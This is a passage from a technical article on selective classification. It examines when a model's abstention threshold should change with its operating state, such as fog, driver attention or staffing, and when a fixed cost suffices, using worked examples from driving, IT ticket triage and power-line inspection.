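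*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting abstentions when nobody can give a precise abstention cost and the bottleneck is how quickly people can process the abstained inputs.

But someone still has to choose the limit, and the choice implies a price. In the earlier example of two normal distributions, suppose the means are two standard deviations apart in clear weather but only one apart in fog. If the team allows the detector to abstain on 33.4% of inputs in both conditions, the results are:

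| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs rejected | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Threshold on the highest posterior | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Implied abstention cost $c$ | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Share of inputs answered wrongly | 4.5% | 16% |

The fixed limit makes the detector act as if abstaining were almost twice as costly in fog, whether or not it is. A limit on errors has the opposite problem. To keep the share of answers that are wrong at its clear-weather level of 6.8%, the detector would have to abstain on about 96% of inputs in fog.

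A single abstention limit across all states can also allow frequent abstentions in a dangerous state. If the driverless state makes up a tenth of inputs, a detector could abstain on half of the driverless inputs and still meet an overall limit of 5%, as long as it always answers in the other states. The team therefore needs separate limits for each state, and for inputs with and without a pedestrian, since an abstention usually does much more harm when a pedestrian is present.

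Sometimes no threshold can meet both limits. In the fog example, the detector can't keep abstentions at 33.4% and wrong answers at 6.8% at the same time. The team must then relax one of the limits, improve the detector, find a safer default action or keep the car off the road in fog. To choose between these, it has to compare the harm from errors, abstentions and lost service, a comparison the limits were meant to avoid.

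## How is a changing cost built into a system, and when is a fixed cost good enough?

A team that has worked out the cost of abstaining in each operating state can build those costs into training, so that the model learns when to abstain as well as what to answer. Or the team can train the model to output a calibrated probability, and have a separate program compare it with a threshold that changes with the operating state while the system runs.

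### Training with a cost c(x)

For models that predict a number, Cheng and colleagues train two functions together. The regressor $h(x)$ gives the prediction, and the rejector $r(x)$ gives a score. The model answers if the score is positive and abstains otherwise. If the true value is $y$, the loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}(h(x)-y)^2 & \text{if } r(x)>0,\\ c(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

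The abstention cost is therefore on the same scale as a squared error. If the model predicts a distance in metres and $c(x)=4$, abstaining has the same penalty as an error of 2 metres.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. This doesn't work for the rejector here, because a small change in $r(x)$ has no effect on the loss unless the score crosses zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore train with a smoother substitute,

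$$\psi=(h(x)-y)^2\,\ell(r(x),-1)+c(x)\,\ell(r(x),+1),$$

where $\ell(r,-1)$ rises and $\ell(r,+1)$ falls as the score increases. One possible choice is the sigmoid loss, which makes these two weights add up to 1. Calling the first one $w$, the loss becomes

$$w\,(h(x)-y)^2+(1-w)\,c(x).$$

With $c(x)=4$, the square of a 3-metre error is 9, which is above the cost, so training lowers $w$ and moves the model towards abstaining on similar inputs. A 1-metre error has the opposite effect. Over many similar inputs, the direction depends on the average squared error, which gives the earlier rule of abstaining when the variance of the true value exceeds $c(x)$.

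Cheng and colleagues prove that minimizing the substitute leads to the right decisions if $\ell$ meets certain conditions, but actual training may not reach that minimum. They point out that a network's errors can be far larger than $c(x)$, in which case abstaining on everything gives the lowest loss.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues do something similar for classification, with a single fixed $c$. Their model has a score $g_k$ for each class $k$, and the loss for an example of class $y$ is

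$$c\,\phi(g_y)+(1-c)\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k),$$

where $\phi$ is small when its argument is large. Suppose a class has posterior $\eta$ on some input. Training pushes its score up with weight $c\eta$ and down with weight $(1-c)(1-\eta)$. The score ends up positive when the first weight is larger, which happens when $\eta>1-c$. With $c=0.1$, a positive score for "pedestrian" means that the posterior is above 0.9.

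### Why an unknown cost favours a run-time threshold

Both of these losses need the abstention cost at training time. If $c$ later rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold should fall to 0.6, but the sign of the score only shows whether the posterior is above 0.9. A team can recover the posterior from the score with some choices of $\phi$, such as the logistic loss, but not with others, such as the hinge loss.

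Cheng and colleagues let the cost of abstaining vary, but only with information in the input. If a robotaxi company halves its remote staff, the cost of abstaining rises even though the images look the same as before. The company would then have to retrain the rejector, unless it had included the staffing level as an input from the start.

A calibrated probability doesn't depend on the costs, so a team can recompute the threshold whenever the costs change. Building the cost into training makes more sense when the cost is known and stable and the probabilities are hard to estimate.

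Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, gives an idea of how far a threshold can move without retraining. The study uses 47,837 support tickets in eight categories. A classifier either sends a ticket to the queue it predicts or leaves it to a person, which Gupta calls triage. A correct queue costs nothing and a wrong one costs 5. For one simple classifier, a logistic regression on the words in the ticket, Gupta varied the cost of triage and chose a threshold for each value on a separate set of tickets:

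| Cost of triage | Break-even probability | Chosen threshold | Average cost per test ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.482 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.698 |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a hypothetical help desk, triage costs 0.5 in quiet hours and 2 in busy ones, with equally many tickets in each. Changing the threshold with the hour gives an average cost of 0.50 per ticket. Based on Gupta's published error rates, keeping it at 0.60 all day would give an average of 0.55. With this fourfold change in the abstention cost, the moving threshold therefore lowers the average cost by about 9%, provided that the system always knows which hours are busy.

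### From a sensed situation to a threshold

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) works out how a vehicle could adjust the uncertainty it accepts. The example is a vehicle that follows another closely. The safe distance depends on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, which depends on road friction. A conventional controller assumes the highest possible friction, 1.1, and keeps a long distance. A learned model can estimate the current friction and allow a shorter distance. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the vehicle in front may then stop sooner than expected.

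The four patterns come from two design choices:

| Output of the model | Fixed limit on uncertainty | Limit that depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| A full probability distribution | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

An uncertainty supervisor is a reject rule that discards the model's estimate and uses the worst case when the uncertainty is above the limit. A safety margin selector never discards the estimate completely, but picks a friction value just high enough to keep the chance of underestimating within the limit.

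The adaptive selector gets from the sensed situation to a distance in four steps. The example uses the friction that Groß and colleagues assume for wet asphalt, with an invented standard deviation of 0.04:

1. The vehicle checks whether a driver is supervising. If so, it accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that its friction value is too low. If not, it accepts only 1 in a million.
2. The model estimates a friction of 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.04.
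3. The selector adds a margin of 4.26 standard deviations with a driver or 4.75 without one. The resulting friction values are 0.81 and 0.83.
4. The controller works out how quickly the vehicle in front could stop. At 80 km/h, its braking distance is 31.0 metres at the lower value and 30.3 metres at the higher one.

Without a supervising driver, the vehicle therefore keeps 0.7 metres more distance. Assuming the worst-case friction would add another 7.4 metres.

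Groß and colleagues simulated many such situations, with a driver supervising half the time. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average safe distances were:

| | Fixed limit | Limit that depends on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.7 m | n/a |
| One estimate and its uncertainty | 12.6 m | 12.3 m |
| A full probability distribution | 10.6 m | 10.4 m |

Moving the limit shortened the distance by about 3%. Using the full distribution shortened it by about 2 metres, so the way the vehicle used the uncertainty mattered much more than moving the limit.

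Even the 3% is hard to interpret, because the simulation measured distance, not harm, and a moving limit can shorten the distance simply by allowing more uncertainty overall. For a fairer comparison, suppose a supervising driver prevents nine in ten collisions, which would justify the tenfold difference between the two limits. A fixed limit of 1.8 in a million then allows the same expected harm as the moving limit. It needs a margin of 4.63 standard deviations, compared with an average of 4.51 for the moving limit. A fixed limit of 1 in a million is safer but needs 4.75. At equal harm, the moving limit therefore reduces the margin only about half as much as it does against the stricter fixed limit.

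### SINADRA and ReSonAte

The only information the vehicle in this simulation needs is whether a driver is supervising. Other designs estimate the current risk from many features of the situation.

One of them is SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, explain that it uses a Bayesian network whose inputs include the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users. The network assigns a risk class to something the vehicle might do next, and the vehicle can then change settings such as its minimum distance to other cars. Groß and colleagues suggest adding perception uncertainty to the network, so that the risk also reflects the chance that the vehicle has misread the scene. As with the severity classes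 in ISO 26262, a team would still have to turn the risk class into costs before computing a rejection threshold.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimate an accident rate directly. They start from a *bow-tie diagram*, a common tool in hazard analysis. It shows threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle, and the consequences on the right, with barriers between them that can stop one event from leading to the next. In their main example, a threat is a slow vehicle in the car's path, and the loss of control is approaching it too fast. The first barrier is the neural network that normally drives the car, and the second is automatic braking based on radar.

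If the barriers stop the chain with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\text{collision rate}=\text{threat rate}\times(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The probabilities change with what the car senses. Suppose it meets one slow vehicle a minute. In clear weather the network handles 90% of these encounters, and the radar braking handles 80% of the rest, so the rate is 0.02 collisions a minute. With a blurred camera and heavy rain, the figures might fall to 60% and 50%, which raises the rate to 0.2. (These numbers are invented. Hartsell and colleagues estimated theirs from simulations.)

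In 608 simulated drives, with weather and camera faults that made collisions common, the method's changing estimate fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the drives. Its log-likelihood was −709.8, compared with −740.7 for the fixed rate, so it gave the actual outcome of a drive about 5% more probability on average. The fixed rate had an advantage because it was calculated from the same drives. But the changing estimate was too high when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

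ReSonAte compares the estimated risk with a preset limit and can trigger a safe action, such as stopping the car. It doesn't set a threshold for abstaining, but its barrier probabilities are useful for calculating one. If radar braking is the only protection left when the detector abstains, and a collision has a harm of 20, then $a_1=20(1-p_2)$, which in the example is 4 in clear weather and 10 in heavy rain.

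### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold computed from the costs is right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In Gupta's main test, sending a ticket to triage costs 1 and sending it to the wrong queue costs 5, so a ticket should go straight to a queue if the prediction has at least an 80% chance of being right. But a threshold of 0.80 on the logistic regression's confidence gave an average cost of 0.556 per ticket, while a threshold of 0.60, chosen on separate data, gave 0.472.

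The classifier was underconfident. Gupta's results imply that about 85% of its predictions with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right, and about 91% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Both accuracies are above the break-even point, but a threshold of 0.80 withholds all of these predictions. To use a moving threshold, a team would first have to correct the confidence scores or choose a threshold from data for each cost, as Gupta did.

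Sometimes a classifier is underconfident about one class and overconfident about another. Suppose a detector should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Its "present" answers are right 92% of the time when its confidence is 80%, but its "absent" answers are right only 88% of the time when its confidence is 95%. A single confidence threshold of 0.9 would withhold these "present" answers and give the less accurate "absent" ones. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed a separate threshold for each class. With thresholds of 0.80 for "present" and 0.97 for "absent", the detector would give these "present" answers and withhold the "absent" ones.

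The best set of class thresholds can't do worse than a single shared threshold on the data used to choose it, because the class thresholds could all be set to the same value. It can do worse on new data, because there are more thresholds to estimate. Class thresholds also can't correct an error that appears only in some conditions. If the detector is underconfident about pedestrians in fog but not in clear weather, it needs a separate correction for fog.

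A threshold can't help if the confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Gupta also tested four language models on 1,000 tickets, each with and without examples in the prompt, for eight conditions in total. All were overconfident, so Gupta recalibrated them on other tickets. At the break-even probability of 0.80, seven of the eight conditions then left every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, sent 19 tickets to a queue, all correctly.

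GPT-4o-mini with examples reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Recalibration lowered its confidence to 48% on every ticket, which is close to its real accuracy but doesn't separate easy tickets from hard ones. With a moving threshold, this model would leave every ticket to a person until the cost of triage rose above 2.6, then send every ticket to a queue, more than half of them to the wrong one.

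Leaving every ticket to a person was the right policy for this model at Gupta's prices, since it cost 1 per ticket and sending every ticket to a queue would have cost about 2.7. The result is weak evidence about language models in general, because these models were small and were given only the category names, without definitions, and at most 24 examples. The logistic regression was trained on more than 33,000 labelled tickets.

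In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues report a similar but broader pattern. They found that poor calibration greatly reduces the value of a model that can abstain, and that simple older models, which are easier to calibrate, can be worth more than complex ones.

### When the system misjudges its operating state

Even with perfect probabilities, a moving threshold can do harm if the system is wrong about its operating state. Suppose a car in city traffic sounds an alert when it abstains, and its detector gives a 0.30 probability of a pedestrian. With the costs from the previous section, braking has an expected cost of 0.70 whether or not the driver is attentive. Abstaining has an expected cost of 0.335 if the driver is attentive, because an attentive driver will usually react to the alert. If the driver is inattentive and ignores the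 alert, $a_1$ is 20 and the expected cost of abstaining is 6.035.

Suppose drivers are inattentive 30% of the time. A fixed rule brakes at this posterior in every case. A moving rule uses a camera that watches the driver, abstains if the driver seems attentive and brakes otherwise. The camera always recognizes an attentive driver but sometimes mistakes an inattentive one for attentive:

| Inattentive drivers mistaken for attentive | Moving rule | Fixed rule |
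|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 16% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.24 | 0.70 |

The moving rule is better with a good camera, but worse if the camera misses more than 16% of inattentive drivers. Mistaking an attentive driver for an inattentive one would do much less damage, because braking when the driver would have reacted adds only 0.365 to the cost, while abstaining with an inattentive driver adds more than 5.

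The car can avoid most of this problem by averaging the abstention cost over both possible states instead of assuming the camera is right. At this posterior, abstaining is worthwhile only if at least 94% of drivers who seem attentive really are. If the camera misses 25% of inattentive drivers, only about 90% are, so the car brakes and does no worse than under the fixed rule. Averaging requires a good estimate of the camera's error rate, which may change, for example at night or when the driver wears sunglasses. ReSonAte treats the environmental conditions as known, and Hartsell and colleagues leave uncertainty about the state to future work.

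### The case for a fixed cost

A moving threshold needs sensors for the operating state, a table of costs and software to combine them. Each of these can fail, so the safety case has to cover them all. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that parts of a dynamic risk system may not meet the standards for safety-critical software. They therefore want to keep a simple conventional layer underneath it that is responsible for safety. In a car, the conventional layer could be radar braking with a fixed threshold that the adaptive layer can't change.

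A fixed threshold is also easier to audit. After an accident, investigators can compare the recorded confidence with one known number. With a moving threshold, they also need to know what state the system sensed, whether it was correct and which version of the cost table was in use. They also need to check how the states were chosen. Groß and colleagues cite a rule in ISO 26262 that a list of driving situations must not be so detailed that it inappropriately lowers the safety level. Otherwise, a team could split city driving into many narrow situations, each rare enough to get a lower exposure rating.

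The people who take over also benefit from stable behaviour. If a system abstains under the same conditions every day, a driver can learn when to expect it, and a manager can plan how many staff to have on duty. These people may find it harder to prepare if the threshold changes for reasons they can't see.

These advantages may outweigh the benefit of a moving threshold, which is small when the abstention cost varies only a little. In the earlier example of two normal distributions, suppose that $c$ alternates between two values, each half the time. The best fixed threshold is the one for the average of the two:

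| The two values of $c$ | Average cost, moving threshold | Average cost, best fixed threshold | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 2% |
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 7% |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 18% |

The reduction in expected loss grows roughly with the square of the difference between the two values. A slightly wrong threshold changes only a few decisions, and in those cases answering and abstaining have almost the same expected loss.

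A system that misjudges its state uses the threshold for the other state, which is twice as far from the right one as the fixed threshold is. Because the loss grows roughly with the square of this distance, it is about four times as large as with the fixed threshold. In all three rows, a system that misjudges either state about a quarter of the time therefore loses the whole benefit of moving the threshold.

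A fixed cost is also good enough when errors and abstentions become more harmful in the same proportion, since this leaves $c$ unchanged. The same is true when few inputs have posteriors between the thresholds for the different states. A better model can also make a fixed cost good enough. In the simulation by Groß and colleagues, changing the accepted uncertainty hardly changed the safe distance when the friction estimates were precise.

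A fixed cost is not good enough when the default action is safe in one common state and dangerous in another, as with the driverless car in the previous section that only sounds an alert. A team in this position could keep much of the simplicity of a fixed rule by using just two or three thresholds and applying the most cautious one whenever the state is unclear.

### Putting a price on every abstention

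A comparison between two rules can go wrong if it assigns no cost to abstentions. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of models that inspect drone photographs of power lines. Each model could answer "normal", "defect" or "cannot judge". The smallest version of InternVL3.5, an open vision-language model, called none of the 766 defective parts normal, so its rate of missed defects was zero. But it answered "cannot judge" on 20.1% of them and raised false alarms on 70% of the normal parts.

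A larger version of the same model rarely abstained or raised a false alarm, but it called 63% of the defective parts normal. Suppose a missed defect is twice as costly as a false alarm. From the published rates, the average costs per photograph are:

| | Abstention costs nothing | Abstention costs as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Larger model | 0.48 | 0.50 |

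In this case, the smaller model looks better only if checking the photographs it leaves unjudged costs nothing. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that if abstaining is free, the smaller model has the lower total cost once a missed defect costs more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. If abstaining costs as much as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 2.7 times.

The share of defective parts matters even more. It was 38% in the test, but real power lines have far fewer defects. If only 1% of parts were defective, the limit would rise from 2.7 to about 148. With so many normal parts, the smaller model's false alarms and abstentions would cost more than the defects it catches are worth, unless a missed defect were extremely expensive.

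Further training on the inspection task removed all abstentions. No training example had "cannot judge" as the right answer, so the models learned never to give it. A team that wants its model to abstain therefore has to reward abstention in training, as Cheng and colleagues do, or add a reject rule afterwards. These models gave only a label, without the confidence score that a reject rule would compare with a threshold.

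Neither Gupta nor Zhang and colleagues tested a cost that changes with a physical operating state. Gupta varied the costs applied to the same set of tickets, and Zhang and colleagues recalculated the cost of the same answers. Groß and colleagues came closer with a simulation in which the accepted level of uncertainty depends on whether a driver is supervising. But they assumed the probabilities, and the simulated vehicle always detected correctly whether the driver was supervising.

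### A fair comparison

A team can compare a fixed threshold with a moving one by applying both to the same trained model, so that any difference in results comes from the thresholds. The team needs recordings from every operating state, divided into one set for choosing the thresholds and another for testing them. The fixed threshold should be the best single value found on the first set, because outperforming a badly chosen one is weak evidence that a moving threshold is better.

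The team then stops adjusting both rules and runs them on the test recordings. The moving rule must use the state the sensors report, while the team calculates the costs from the true state, which people can label by hand. Giving the rule the true state would hide the sensor errors that can make it perform worse than a fixed threshold.

The team should report the total cost of errors and abstentions for each state as well as overall. A rule that changes with the state could slightly reduce the cost in thousands of harmless situations and still cause more accidents in a rare dangerous one.

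The comparison should also include always answering and always abstaining. Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs, and the policy chosen in advance had a lower cost than both in 14. In one of the other two, its cost was 0.2% higher than that of always answering.

The comparison should also cover more than one split of the data. When Zhang and colleagues compared two models three times with different random seeds, one model was ahead twice and the other once. Images from the same drive or place are similar, so they should be kept in the same set when the data is split.

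Estimating the failure rate in a rare state takes a lot of data. If a test records no failures in $n$ cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases from a dangerous state and no failures, the rate could still be about 1%, which is far too high for emergency braking.

Recordings are also limited because they show only what happened after the system's actual decision, not what would have happened if it had abstained. To account for those missing outcomes, the cost table uses estimates, such as the chance that a driver reacts to an alert. A team can check these estimates in a simulator or on a test track by making the system abstain in each state and measuring what happens.
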